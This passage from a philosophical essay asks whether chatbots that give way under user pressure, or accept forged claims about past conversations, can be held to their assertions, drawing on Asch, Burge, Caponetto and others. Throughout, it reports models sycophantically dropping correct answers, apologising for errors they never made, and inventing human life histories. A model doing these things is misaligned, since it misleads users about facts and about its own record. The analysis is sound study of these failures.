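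Being unfaithful to a view can mean going against a belief or going back on a claim. The participant who sees that line 3 matches and says "1" goes against a belief, yet he is answerable for "1". The person who says "408" and then agrees to 418 to keep the peace goes back on a claim, and perhaps on a belief as well. A chatbot could go back on a claim without having beliefs, provided that it can be answerable for what it says. Critics who call it servile in the full sense also suggest that it still has the right answer somewhere and is suppressing it. Whether that happens inside a model is a separate empirical question.

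### The situationist doubt

Some philosophers, known as situationists, doubt that most people have the kind of character this reading attributes to them. They cite experiments in which small and apparently irrelevant features of a situation had a large effect on what people did. They argue that conduct depends much less on stable traits such as honesty or courage than we usually suppose. Mark Alfano's *Expanding the Situationist Challenge to Responsibilist Virtue Epistemology* (2012) extended the argument from moral to intellectual virtues.

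Asch's results are useful to a situationist. An intellectually courageous person should report what they see whether or not anyone else does. Asch's participants mostly did so when one other person agreed with them, but often didn't after that person changed sides, although the lines were just as easy to compare. If one ally makes that much difference, it seems wrong to call the participants courageous, but equally wrong to call them generally spineless, since someone who conforms in front of eight unanimous students may argue stubbornly with his brother that evening.

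The evidence on whether people are consistent in how much they conform is mixed. Asch found some consistency within a single session. He ran a longer version of his experiment with 36 critical comparisons and 19 participants, and those who began by resisting completely or by conforming heavily changed least as it went on. But he left open whether the same people would behave the same way in other kinds of situations. Franzen and Mader measured intelligence, self-esteem, the need for social approval and five broad personality traits, and only openness to experience was clearly related to conformity across the whole sample. They caution that their short questionnaires may have missed real differences, and that the openness result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

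If Alfano is right, the claim that "chatbots have poor epistemic character, just as conforming people do" is wrong about people. This weakens poor character as an explanation of yielding, but it does little to help the sceptic. Even if people have no robust intellectual traits and what they stand by depends heavily on who else is in the room, they still make assertions, and others still hold them to what they say. Assertoric commitment would then not require a steady character, so a chatbot's lack of one would not count against its having commitments. A defender of the chatbot might do better to drop the word "character" and say only that speakers can be answerable for claims they don't reliably stand by.

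Trait terms may describe a trained model even better than they describe a person. Sycophancy, if training has produced it, comes from the same fixed model in every conversation, whereas a student's willingness to contradict a group depends partly on his mood, upbringing and friends. This is speculative, though, and a model's tendency to agree could depend on the wording of a message as much as Asch's results depended on whether the subject had an ally.

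### Cappelen and Dever's comparison with people

Cappelen and Dever offer the most general version of the comparison. They mainly discuss whether language models understand, plan and believe, and they argue against critics who infer from bad mistakes that a model does none of these things. They call it a fallacy to treat poor performance as evidence that a capacity is missing altogether. Children contradict themselves, invent things and refuse to defend what they say, but nobody doubts that they have thoughts.

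One of Cappelen and Dever's examples is close to yielding. In a well-known puzzle, a farmer has to ferry a fox, a chicken and a bag of grain across a river, one at a time, without leaving the fox alone with the chicken or the chicken alone with the grain. Cappelen and Dever made the puzzle impossible by adding a rule that the grain would eat the fox if left alone with it. ChatGPT gave the standard solution. Whenever they pointed out a problem, it switched to another plan, and it would apparently have gone on switching forever without noticing that no plan could work. The critic concludes that ChatGPT never reasoned about the puzzle. In another altered version, the boat is big enough for everything. Cappelen and Dever compare ChatGPT's handling of that version to a student who reads too quickly and answers the familiar question. When they told ChatGPT to read it carefully, it got the answer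 right.

They accept that the comparison fails if a system performs badly enough. There is plausibly a level of performance below which nobody should credit a system with the capacity, but they insist that an ordinary eight-year-old must be above it. They also consider answers so strange that they cast doubt on the earlier, sensible ones. Someone who says "St. Louis" when asked for the capital of Missouri has made an understandable mistake (it is Jefferson City). "Nigeria" is harder to make sense of, and "Only on Tuesdays" would make most people suspect that the speaker hadn't registered the question at all. An explanation can still restore confidence, for instance if the speaker had misheard it as a question about a yoga class.

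When asked for the record for crossing the English Channel on foot, ChatGPT named a man and gave his time. Cappelen and Dever then asked whether anyone could walk across, and it said no. They suggest that ChatGPT may have a character trait, a powerful compulsion to do what people ask of it. The first question assumed something false, so no direct answer was correct, but ChatGPT gave one anyway. A forged claim such as "Last week you told me it was 398" also assumes something false, and a chatbot with this trait would tend to apologise when it ought to question the assumption. On that account, the apology is a symptom of excessive compliance and is little evidence about whether the chatbot makes claims elsewhere.

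This approach can explain too much, since a sympathetic observer can invent a character trait for almost any mistake. Cappelen and Dever accept that it has limits, and they give the example of ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that used simple patterns to turn a user's sentences back into questions. They say that ELIZA's ability was too inflexible and narrow to count as conversation, whereas a language model responds to fine details across an enormous range of subjects.

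They have a more useful test for hard cases. Suppose a safecracker fails to open a safe. His employers could go on believing that he can open safes but sometimes fails, or they could credit him with less, such as the ability to open mechanical and digital locks but not biometric ones. His employers should choose the description that better explains and predicts what he does. Saying only that he goes through the motions of safecracking would never be wrong, but it would give them little help in planning a robbery.

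None of this answers Roy's objection that a model has nothing to lose. Asch's participants had reputations, and some knew the people they were disagreeing with. Cappelen and Dever discuss a similar argument by Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, who hold that language models cannot assert because nothing is good or bad for them and so nobody can sanction them. One could reply that a speaker can assert without being open to sanctions, but Cappelen and Dever accept that anyone who says this must give a positive reason for it.

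### How far the comparison holds

Saying that chatbots only do what Asch's participants did means comparing one user with a unanimous group of eight people. When only one person contradicted them, Asch's participants went wrong in 3.6% of comparisons, so the comparable human rate on plain matters of fact is close to zero. Gemini conceded every time in Piwek's trials, with one user and no audience. Part of the gap may reflect the task, because Gemini's multiplications were harder for it than matching lines is for people. The models that Sokol and colleagues tested also faced more pressure, with 20 challenges in a row, whereas Asch's lone opponent merely gave a different answer.

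The comparison is better for forged claims. Hall and colleagues needed only one experimenter with a clipboard to mislead participants, and Kassin and Kiechel needed only an experimenter and one false witness. People seem considerably easier to mislead about what they said or did than about what is in front of them.

Asch's participants also stood by other things. They conformed on some comparisons and resisted on others, and when the group answered correctly they made just three mistakes in 738 judgements. Asch didn't study how they behaved outside the experiment, but his report contains one incidental piece of evidence. After each session the experimenter explained the deception and asked the participant to promise to keep it secret. Asch needed students who had not heard about the trick, and he reports that the secrecy held remarkably well. So young men who would not stand by what they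 saw in front of eight others apparently did keep their word to the experimenter.

A chatbot's behavior looks similar. If it agrees in one conversation that the answer is 418, it will very probably say 408 again when another user asks in a new one. That is evidence of a stable disposition to give the right answer, which a purely random speaker would lack. It is weaker evidence of keeping to a commitment, because the students remembered their promise and kept it, whereas the chatbot merely starts each conversation with the same disposition.

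Suppose a clerk agrees with whoever spoke to him last, on every subject. If he privately keeps his own opinions and acts on them when he places a bet or chooses a doctor, he is extraordinarily servile, and his friends can reasonably tell him so. He is like the participants who saw the right line but called out the wrong one.

If a man's private opinions change with every speaker, as his stated ones do, the charge of servility no longer applies to him. People might still criticise him for having no mind of his own, but that criticism assumes that he could have formed opinions and neglected to. Nobody criticises an echo in this way, because an echo can't form opinions. Criticising a chatbot for having no mind of its own would therefore again assume that it can form opinions, which is the point in dispute.

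Cappelen and Dever's test gives the same result. "He agrees with the last speaker" predicts everything this second clerk will say, and adding that he has views but lacks firmness doesn't improve the prediction. The shorter description fails for Asch's participants, because it gets about two thirds of their critical answers wrong and can't explain why they matched the lines correctly in the interview. A description that predicts their behaviour has to include what they saw as well as what the others said.

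We can therefore read a model's yielding as poor epistemic character only if the yielding has limits, and the sceptic could accept this. Sokol and colleagues' newer models did yield only within limits, so the last message alone would not have predicted their replies. A model that conceded 418 to an insistent user, but returned to 408 when the same user calmly asked it to check, would look much more like Asch's students than like the clerk.

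## The argument that a model cannot be faulted over a past it cannot check

Calling a chatbot servile implies that it could have done better. That is fair when it gives up 408, because it could have redone the multiplication. It is less clearly fair when a user opens a conversation with "Last week you told me it was 398". The chatbot has not seen last week's conversation, if there was one, and may have no way of looking it up. Its defender can argue as follows:

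1. A speaker is at fault for a mistake only if the speaker could have avoided it.
2. A model often cannot find out what it said in the past.
3. So a model that accepts a false account of its past is often not at fault.
4. If accepting the false account is no fault, it shows nothing about whether the model holds commitments.
5. So a model's acceptance of forged claims does not show that it holds no commitments.

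The opening premise is a version of "ought implies can", a principle that philosophers usually trace to Kant. It holds that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. One apparent exception is a man who gambles away his rent money. He cannot pay on the first of the month, but his landlord can still blame him, because he could have kept the money. This exception doesn't cover the chatbot, which did nothing to cause its ignorance of last week, since its developers decided what to store.

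The step from saying that the model is not at fault to saying that its mistake shows nothing is weaker. A colour-blind witness who gets the colour of a car wrong is not at fault, yet his mistake is good evidence that he can't tell red from green. A chatbot's faultless mistake could likewise show that it lacks something commitment requires. The defender therefore has to say what the mistake is evidence of. According to the strong form of the sceptical argument, what a model has said makes no difference to which claims it accepts as its own. We can test that only where the model has some access to what it said, because without a record even a speaker who would follow it scrupulously has nothing to follow.

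### What the model has in front of it

The chatbot that moves from 408 to 418 can't be excused for lacking access to its earlier answer, because that answer is in the transcript. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether six models could tell words they had generated from words they had read. While the words were still in context, every model correctly identified all of its own, which the paper attributes to simple retrieval. The models were less reliable about words they had read, and one small model did no better than chance in one version of the test, but much of this error came from misreading the words.

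The transcript may still lack the model's reasons. In an example from Barnett's *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?*, a detective infers from clues that Professor Plum committed a murder. He later reports this to the chief of police without recalling the clues. Years afterwards he has forgotten the conclusion too, and he finds it in his old diary. Barnett argues that as long as the detective remembers his conclusion, the clues are still his reasons, and his belief is as good as they were. The chief never saw the clues and needs grounds for trusting the detective, as does the detective himself when he reads his diary.

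A model that reads "408" under its own label is more like the detective with the diary than the one who remembers. It has the conclusion in writing, but it doesn't have the working unless the application kept it. We shouldn't fault it for being unable to report how it got 408. But it still has what it needs to defend the answer, because it can multiply again, whereas the detective cannot easily collect his clues again.

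One could object that the transcript should count as a chatbot's memory rather than its diary, because it is the only memory the chatbot has. Barnett considers similar views, which count outside sources of information as part of a person's mind. But other people can forge turns in a transcript, just as they can write in someone's diary, and this is a reason to prefer the comparison with a diary.

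Suppose a developer puts "17 × 24 = 398" under the model's label. The model can now read the record, but the record is false because the model didn't write that line. Similarly, a person might be shown a letter, in what looks like their own handwriting, saying that 17 × 24 is 398. They might reject it because they remember never writing it. Shoemaker (1970) explains why memory has a special authority here. If you have a full and accurate memory of shouting, you can't be wrong that you were the person who shouted. But you can read every word of a letter correctly and still be wrong about who wrote it.

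A model has only the letter to go on, so we shouldn't blame it for accepting a good forgery as its own, just as we wouldn't blame a person who did so because someone had copied their handwriting well. But the forgery doesn't excuse the model for endorsing what the letter says, because anyone who can multiply can see that 398 is wrong, whoever wrote it.

### Taking the user's word

When a user tells a chatbot what happened in another session, the chatbot has no record to read, only the user's word. People normally believe what others tell them without checking. In *Content Preservation* (1993), the philosopher Tyler Burge defended this habit with what he called the Acceptance Principle. Roughly, we have a right to accept what someone presents to us as true if we understand it and have no stronger reason not to. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)*, he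 reasoned that speech is a sign of thought, thought is a sign of a rational source, and we can rely on rational sources to present the truth.

Burge calls this right an *entitlement*. A person can have one without being able to explain it or even knowing about it. For example, a child can be entitled to believe her mother about the bus times without having a theory of testimony.

Burge modelled the case of testimony partly on memory. Someone working through a long proof relies on memory to preserve the earlier steps, along with whatever warrant they had. The person doesn't add a premise that their memory is reliable, and if everyone had to, nobody could complete any reasoning that took time. Burge argued that testimony passes a claim from one mind to another much as memory passes it from one time to another. He at first concluded that the warrant for some beliefs based on testimony doesn't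 depend on experience. He withdrew that conclusion in 2013, because we have to perceive the words, but he still held that we have a default right to accept what we are told.

If Burge is right, and if a chatbot can believe things at all, then a chatbot that believes the user's report is entitled to that belief, not merely excused for it. Ordinary use gives this some support. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined logged chats in which users referred to sessions that the model couldn't access. One user asked the model to redo "the previous programming problem you solved" with the answers in dollars and cents. Another explained that their laptop had died during a conversation about physics. Neither user had any obvious reason to make this up.

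The models in those logs responded to the reports differently. One asked for more detail about the programming problem without mentioning that it had no memory of it. The model in the physics chat appeared to play along, and asked whether the user would like to continue the conversation. When a third user asked, "do you remember our last convo?", the model indicated that it could not.

The default right gives way when there are stronger reasons for doubt. Usually one of the best reasons to doubt a report about my own past is that I don't remember what it describes. If a stranger tells me that I promised him £50 last week, I reject the claim because I would expect to remember the promise. A man with severe amnesia can't reason like this. When somebody tells him, "Last week you said the bank closes at four", his failure to remember is no evidence either way, so he has to treat the report as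 he would a report about anyone else.

The chatbot's position is similar. But an amnesiac who understands his condition knows that people can exploit it. He might sensibly go along with the remark about the bank, but he would be foolish to sign a confession on the same evidence. A chatbot that can state that it doesn't see other sessions has the information it needs to be just as cautious.

### The hedged answer

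A reply can be wrong without being blameworthy. Many philosophers hold that people should assert only what they know. A chatbot that says "I told you 398 last week" breaks that rule if it never did, however natural the mistake. *The norm of assertion and blame* describes how defenders of the rule separate breaking it from deserving blame. A speaker can break it blamelessly, as Marsili's medieval scholar did, or follow it and still deserve blame.

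The defender's best position is therefore that a chatbot which confesses to having said 398 has committed a breach but is not to blame for it. Whether it is to blame depends on what else it could have said. For example, it could have said, "I have no record of that; if I said it, it was wrong, because 17 × 24 is 408."

The chatbot is able to give every part of this answer. It can confirm that it has no record by reading the text in front of it, and it can check the product by multiplying. The conditional in the middle makes no claim about what happened last week. Lack of access excuses the chatbot for not denying the report and for leaving the question of authorship open. But "ought implies can" does not excuse it for saying "I'm sorry, I got that wrong last week", because it could have given this better answer instead.

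Christensen and Kornblith (1997), in *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*, help to explain why a belief about the number and a belief about who produced it are justified differently. They object to Burge's claim that perceiving a speaker's words is not part of the justification for believing them. Ben believes there is a stop sign on the corner because Mary told him. If he learns that he hallucinated her remark, he loses his justification. But someone who has followed a proof of Pythagoras' theorem with the help of a diagram is still justified after learning that they hallucinated the diagram, because the proof does not depend on it.

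The chatbot's belief that it once said 398 is like Ben's belief about the stop sign. If the user admits to inventing last week's conversation, the chatbot has no reason left to hold that belief. Its belief that 17 × 24 is 408 is like the theorem, and nothing the user admits about last week could affect it.

A defender could answer that the confession needs no excuse either, because if the user's word gives the chatbot a right to believe that it said 398, it may also say so, just as people pass on what others have told them. But "I got that wrong last week" sounds like independent confirmation from the supposed author rather than something passed on. A user who was unsure whether they had misread the number, or had been using a different chatbot, would now feel sure, although the only evidence is still their own report. The chatbot could avoid this problem by saying "From what you say, I got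 that wrong."

Insisting on "if I said it" can seem evasive, and an employee who says "Sorry we gave you the wrong figure" before checking the file is usually being kind. Apologizing before checking hardly matters when the question is a multiplication, but it matters more when the user has lost money, as in the Copilot case, or is trying to work out which of several sources misled them.

Current models can give something like the hedged answer, but not reliably. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of risks to children, includes two replies to a user grieving for a fantasy story they say they built with the chatbot. Claude Fable 5 answered, "I don't have memories of our past conversations", and explained that it could not restore an earlier way of responding. GPT-5.4 offered to try to find "that voice again". But Claude's reply also referred to "the story we built", which accepted that the collaboration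 had taken place. The benchmark rated both replies unacceptable, but it grades child safety, not honesty.

Missing records do not explain every false statement a model makes about its past. *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026) examined replies in which a model invents a human life for itself, such as having volunteered on a youth crisis line. When users shared a personal experience and invited a response in kind, a reasoning model did this on about 40% of turns. The rate was still 22% with only a plain assistant prompt, but an instruction could remove the behaviour. A model can work out that it never volunteered on a crisis line without a record of earlier sessions. Inventing a childhood is different from accepting a report about a multiplication, but it is a reason not to blame every false first-person claim on lack of access.

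### What memory features change

Some chatbots can now look up past conversations, depending on the product and its settings. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that people on paid plans can ask Claude to search their past chats and Claude will link to the conversations it finds. Storyboard18's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT to surface information from past conversations* (2026) reported in January that ChatGPT could draw on any conversation in a subscriber's account and link to the original thread.

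These features remove much of the excuse. If the chatbot can search for 398 but apologises without searching, it can be faulted for not checking.

A search can confirm the user's report more easily than refute it. If it finds a chat in which the chatbot gave 398, that is strong evidence for the report. If it finds nothing, the conversation may have happened in an incognito chat, which Claude does not search, or inside a project that the search doesn't cover. The user may also have deleted the chat or been talking to another company's chatbot. The honest reply after a failed search is therefore still hedged, but Claude can say "I looked and couldn't find it" instead of "I have no record".

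Saved notes are less useful than a search for checking what the chatbot said. Claude's notes mostly concern the user's work, preferences and projects, so a missing note about 398 proves almost nothing. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that memory doesn't keep every detail of every conversation, and that the sources listed under a reply may not include everything that shaped it.

The notes also change. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that combines information from many chats and revises it over time. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. That is a sensible guess, but if the user cancelled the trip without mentioning it, ChatGPT could have a note about a trip that never happened. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*,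 factual recall on OpenAI's own tests rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, so it still failed on about one question in six.

A memory system can invent or lose information when it extracts it from a conversation, updates what it has stored, or answers questions from it, so *HaluMem* (2025) tests each stage separately. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) found that models rarely invented memories in normal use but did so more often over hundreds of consecutive updates. In its accounting task, a single missing or invented transaction usually made the final settlement wrong.

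Christensen and Kornblith point out that people reconstruct what they remember at every stage, under the influence of their other beliefs. *Is Memory Preservation?* also questions whether memory simply preserves what we once established, but allows that we may reason from what we remember without first proving that our memory is reliable. If people may rely on fallible memories, it would be odd to forbid a chatbot to rely on its notes merely because they are fallible.

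The person making the accusation can write to the chatbot's memory. Claude's users can edit its notes or tell it what to remember, so a user could have it store "Claude told me that 17 × 24 is 398" and cite the note a week later. The note would look like a record, but it would only be the user's testimony and would add no evidence to what the user says now.

The words may also come from a different model. The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini update makes it easy to import memories* reports that Gemini users can import summaries from ChatGPT or Claude and upload whole chat histories. If ChatGPT once gave the user 398, Gemini could find the figure in an imported conversation without having produced it. Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps* also warns that Gemini may sometimes wrongly display the label for using earlier chats.

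### Excuse and exemption

The claim that nobody can fault the chatbot may mean either of two things. Strawson (1962), in *Freedom and Resentment*, considered what makes people give up the resentment they would normally feel towards someone who has injured them. They may learn something about the act, such as that the person was pushed or didn't know it would do any harm. Or they may learn something about the person, such as that he is a small child or is severely mentally ill. Holton, in *Free Will XI*, a set of lecture notes on a 1987 paper by Gary Watson, describes people in the second group as "scarcely" agents.

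Philosophers now call a consideration about the act an *excuse*, which clears a responsible party of one failure. They call a consideration about the person an *exemption*, which takes someone out of the practice of blaming altogether. Watson explains exemptions by treating blame as a demand addressed to the person blamed, which is pointless if that person cannot understand it.

A chatbot that doesn't know what it said last week seems to have an excuse. If it does, it is like the medieval scholar, able to hold commitments but badly placed on this occasion to know the truth. This counts against the sceptic's view, but it assumes without proving that the chatbot is a responsible party.

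A defender might instead mean that a chatbot is exempt from blame. On this view, it makes no sense to hold a chatbot to anything, because it only continues a text. But this accepts the sceptic's conclusion that the chatbot holds no commitments. A defender who wants to say that the chatbot's claims commit it has to argue that it has an excuse.

The choice is slightly less stark than this suggests, because Strawson and Watson were writing about moral blame. An eight-year-old who says that whales are fish is not a full moral agent, but we can still ask her how she knows and expect her to take it back when we show her an encyclopedia. A chatbot might similarly be exempt from resentment and still owe reasons for what it says. The sceptic's argument succeeds only if the exemption also covers the duty to defend or withdraw claims.

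The exemption could also be limited to past conversations, so that a chatbot answers for everything in its current transcript and nothing outside it. This would fit what the chatbot can check and leave it fully answerable for 408. But if it really did say 398 last week, and the user relied on that, someone ought to answer for the claim.

Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that responsibility for what a chatbot says cannot be passed to a human or a company. An assertion always creates a commitment to the person addressed, and treating the chatbot as somebody's proxy does not account for that commitment. For Löhr, the responsibility appears to belong to the chatbot itself, so we must either conclude that chatbots don't really speak or widen our notion of responsibility to include them.

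A chatbot that answers only for its current transcript would need a wider notion of this kind, and it would be bad at honoring commitments it made in earlier conversations. The user could paste in last week's conversation so that the chatbot at least had something to read and correct, but a pasted conversation is as easy to forge as a single turn.

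## Whether a commitment survives being given up

A person can be bad at honouring a commitment only if they have one. In *Actually, Scratch That!*, Caponetto gives the example of a teenager who promises to study for a history test and then plays video games all afternoon. Her parents may well conclude that she never meant it, but they can reproach her for breaking the promise only because she made it.

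If a commitment is a disposition to stand by a claim, the chatbot that gives up its answer of 408 at the first objection was barely committed to it. If a commitment is instead a normative status, the chatbot acquired one by saying "408" in the right circumstances. Giving up the answer can then end the commitment, but it can't show that the chatbot never had one.

The philosopher Quill Kukla holds a view between these two, that people's normative statuses can differ only if their dispositions to behave also differ. Caponetto doesn't adopt this view, partly because a remark that changed people's dispositions in unforeseen ways could then become a speech act the speaker never tried to perform. Even Kukla's view gives the sceptic limited help, because the dispositions need not all be the speaker's. A user who is told 408 may become disposed to rely on it, and to demand an explanation if it proves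 wrong, even if the chatbot would readily back down.

### What a retraction needs in order to work

Caponetto calls retraction a *higher-order* speech act because it changes the effects of an earlier one. A retraction cancels those effects, whereas an apology for a rude remark is about the remark but leaves its effects in place. If someone asserts that 17 × 24 is 408 and then takes it back, listeners lose the right to ask for reasons and to repeat the figure on the speaker's authority.

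A retraction ends a commitment only from then on. Suppose the user is tiling a floor and orders 408 tiles because the chatbot gave that number, and only afterwards objects to it. Although the chatbot then changes its answer, it was answerable for 408 when the user placed the order, assuming that it can be answerable for anything.

Caponetto lists eight conditions for a fully successful retraction. Among other things, the earlier act must have taken place and been valid, the person retracting it must be the one who performed it, and its effects must still be in force. If any of these conditions fails, the retraction is void and cancels nothing. Insincerity or inconsistent behaviour afterwards makes a retraction defective but doesn't void it.

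These conditions support the defender's reply that yielding is evidence of a commitment. Speakers can retract only speech acts they have performed, so if the chatbot really retracts 408, it must have asserted 408.

The argument is valid, but the sceptic can reject its starting point. Caponetto imagines a fake police officer who orders a driver to hand over his licence, then takes the order back as the driver reaches for his wallet. The driver believes he was briefly under an obligation, but he never was, and the officer had no order to retract. The sceptic can likewise say that the chatbot's "I was wrong to say 408" has the form of a retraction but retracts nothing, because "408" was never an assertion. Since a valid retraction and a void one can look identical in a transcript, the defender and the sceptic both need separate grounds for their views on whether "408" was an assertion.

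The forged claim is easier to classify. If the chatbot never said 398, "I was wrong to tell you 398" retracts nothing on any view, and the chatbot should instead deny having said it.

When you retract a claim, you admit that you made it, but not necessarily that you were at fault. If Tom promises to come to dinner, you can tell the other guests that he is coming and take it back when his car breaks down, without having done anything wrong. So a chatbot that withdraws 398 without apologizing still gives a false account of what it said.

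### The commitment store, line by line

A commitment store shows where the two conversations differ. Here is the first conversation, with the chatbot's explicit withdrawal of 408 added at the end.

| What happens | Added to the chatbot's store | Removed | Store afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for 17 × 24 | Nothing | Nothing | Empty |
| The chatbot answers 408 | 408 | Nothing | 408 |
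| The user objects that it is 418 | Nothing (418 goes into the user's store) | Nothing | 408 |
| The chatbot agrees that it is 418 | 418 | Nothing | 408 and 418 |
| The chatbot says it was wrong to say 408 | Nothing | 408 | 418 |

The objection obliges the chatbot to respond but doesn't remove its commitment. Marsili allows withdrawal as a response, though it is a weak one here. If the chatbot agrees to 418 and says nothing more, the user can fairly ask which of the two answers it means.

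According to the strong form of the sceptical argument, a fully compliant chatbot's commitment store would contain only what the user wanted at each moment. That fits the chatbot's agreement to 418 but not its original answer of 408. The user asked the question without suggesting a figure, so nobody could have got 408 from the user's messages without doing the multiplication.

In the second conversation, the chatbot accepts the user's report about last week. In the last two rows, which are an addition, the user confesses.

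| What happens | Added to the chatbot's store | Removed | Store afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user reports that the chatbot said 398 last week | Nothing | Nothing | Empty |
| The chatbot agrees that it said so | "I said 398 last week" | Nothing | "I said 398 last week" |
| The chatbot says that 398 was wrong and takes it back | "398 is wrong" | Nothing, because 398 was not there | "I said 398 last week" and "398 is wrong" |
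| The chatbot says that the answer is 408 | 408 | Nothing | Those two claims and 408 |
| The user admits to inventing the report | Nothing | Nothing | Unchanged |
| The chatbot withdraws its admission | Nothing | "I said 398 last week" | "398 is wrong" and 408 |

The attempt to take back 398 fails, but the withdrawal in the last row works because the chatbot did say that it had given the wrong figure.

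Now suppose that the chatbot did say 398 last week, and that we keep one store across all its sessions with this user. The store then already contains 398, so the chatbot succeeds in taking it back. The chatbot's words and the text available to it are the same in both versions, so whether it retracts anything depends on what happened last week.

If a developer has planted 398 in the transcript under the chatbot's label, anyone who compiles the store from that transcript will enter the figure by mistake. The remedy is to correct the store, which resembles what Caponetto calls *annulment*, as when a couple learn that a fake priest conducted their wedding and a court declares that they were never married, rather than ending a marriage.

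A retraction must also reach the right audience. A philosopher can't retract a published claim by telling a friend in a bar that he has changed his mind. So if the chatbot tells a different user that 398 was wrong, it hasn't retracted the claim for the person it misinformed, and a company that quietly replaces a faulty model with a better one hasn't retracted what the old model told people. *Nevermind*, a chapter by Bussière-Caraes, Incurvati and colleagues, treats retraction as a proposal that changes what the parties take for granted only if the others accept it. Caponetto requires acceptance only for some acts, such as a knight's withdrawal of an oath to the Queen. The user who objected to 408 accepts its withdrawal, so the two accounts agree about that conversation.

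Suppose a chatbot answers 408, concedes under challenge that the answer is 418, and two messages later uses 408 to work out the cost of the tiles. Kukla and Dan Steinberg discuss a similar case, in which a technology executive takes back the statement that women don't make good programmers but goes on hiring only men. They say that the retraction fails. Caponetto thinks it stands, because a reporter could no longer demand evidence for the original statement. In Caponetto's view, the insincere part was the executive's explanation, "I was wrong to generalize". Kukla and Steinberg's view implies that the chatbot is still committed to 408, while Caponetto's implies that it is committed to 418 and behaving inconsistently. Neither view treats the inconsistency as a sign that the chatbot never asserted 408.

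### When a speaker has to retract

These conditions determine when a speaker can retract an assertion, and John MacFarlane gives a rule for when a speaker must. *Honest but Wrong* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases the rule as requiring a speaker to retract an earlier assertion if its content is not true as assessed from the speaker's present situation. MacFarlane refers to the present situation because he thinks the truth of some claims, such as claims about what might be the case, can depend on who assesses them and when, though this complication doesn't arise for multiplication.

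The rule never required the chatbot to retract 408, because 408 is correct. It doesn't forbid the retraction either, since it covers only when retraction is compulsory. But if the chatbot now asserts 418, the rule requires it to retract that, even if the user is happy with the answer. The rule requires retraction because a claim is false, and an objection matters only because it may be a sign of that.

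Icard and colleagues build a formal model of the duty to retract. A speaker acts at step 0 and again at step 1, by which time its beliefs may have changed. D₀ is the set of acts the speaker has performed by the end of step 0, and D₁ is the set by the end of step 1. In the model, D₀ ⊆ D₁, because nobody can unsay an utterance. This matches Caponetto's point that a retraction doesn't erase the past.

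In the model, a speaker can retract an assertion at step 1 only if they made it at step 0, no longer believe it, and think the listener would still find it credible. An assertion that meets these conditions counts as *retracted* or *not retracted*, depending on whether the speaker retracts it. An assertion that the speaker still believes counts as *maintained*.

Icard and colleagues give the example of a legal assistant who tells a client in good faith that there are 30 days to appeal, then learns that there are only 15. They prove that a duty not to assert what one disbelieves never requires the assistant to correct the error, because the assistant believed the statement when making it. They therefore add a duty of *persistent honesty*, which forbids a speaker to let someone go on believing what the speaker has stopped believing. A standard based only on consequences also requires the correction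 while the client can still appeal, but not once the deadline has passed and the harm is unavoidable.

Under the model, how the chatbot's answers are classified depends on what it believes. If it still believes 408 when it agrees to 418, its first assertion counts as maintained, it can't retract that assertion, and asserting 418 is a lie. If it has come to believe 418, it sincerely retracts a true claim and sincerely asserts a false one. It can't retract the forged 398 whatever it believes, because it didn't assert 398 at step 0.

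Caponetto reaches the same conclusion about the forgery but a different one about belief. A boss can cancel an order while still wanting the work done, and by the same reasoning a speaker can retract a claim while still believing it. Caponetto's account seems better for deciding what the user may demand. Once the chatbot has withdrawn 408, the user can't demand a defence of it on the grounds that the chatbot might privately still believe it. The formal model is more useful for deciding whether the chatbot was honest, but it takes the speaker's later beliefs as given and offers no way to discover them.

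### Finding someone to hold to the claim

The sceptic can accept this account of how commitments begin and end, and still reply that a chatbot is not the kind of thing that can have commitments.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for being able to assert. A speaker's outputs must have a descriptive function, meaning that their job is to say how things are. A model trained only to predict text doesn't meet this requirement, but further training for correctness may give its outputs that function. The other requirement is that the agents a speaker deals with can sanction it, which breaks down into three conditions:

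1. Those agents keep track of how credible the speaker is.
2. The speaker is sensitive to their doing so.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Users can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and Butlin and Viebahn accept that training on human ratings might make a model sensitive to people's assessments. They argue that such a model still fails the third condition, because it has no interests and so nothing can be good or bad for it. They suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about something in itself or its surroundings, to have interests.

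They use a thermometer to show why the first two conditions are not enough. The thermometer has a button that people press when a reading is wrong, and after a certain number of presses it cleans and recalibrates itself. People can judge its reliability, and it responds to their judgements. Yet it seems wrong to say that it asserts that the room is at 20 degrees, or that pressing the button punishes it.

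We could say that this thermometer yields, since enough mischievous presses would make it recalibrate for no reason. If an engineer fitted a filter that blocked unfounded complaints, the thermometer would recalibrate only for well-founded ones. But it would still have nothing to lose, so Butlin and Viebahn would still deny that it asserts. They would have to say the same of a chatbot that defended 408 against every bad objection and withdrew it only in response to a good one.

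In *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*, a keynote talk to dialogue researchers, Schlangen (2025) reaches the same conclusion from the idea of commitment. Someone who asserts something without good reason may face consequences ranging from mild annoyance to the loss of their freedom. Schlangen argues that something is a commitment only if breaking it can have consequences. He thinks that only a person, an individual with reasons to care for itself, can face consequences in the relevant sense. On his view, a chatbot's output may look like an assertion and be believed, but the listener has no right to rely on it because no consequences can be enforced against the chatbot.

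Schlangen also considers training a chatbot to disagree more, withhold information or end a conversation as a remedy, but he objects that this wouldn't change its relationship to the user. Users can abandon a bad model and developers can retrain it, but he calls this accountability "only in aggregate", and it does little for the user who bought ten tiles too many.

The principle about consequences is too strong if it means that somebody must be able to penalise the speaker, since Marsili's anonymous poster is answerable even if nobody can reach them. Schlangen could reply that the poster is a person and so is the right kind of speaker, but the argument would then depend on personhood, which needs its own defence.

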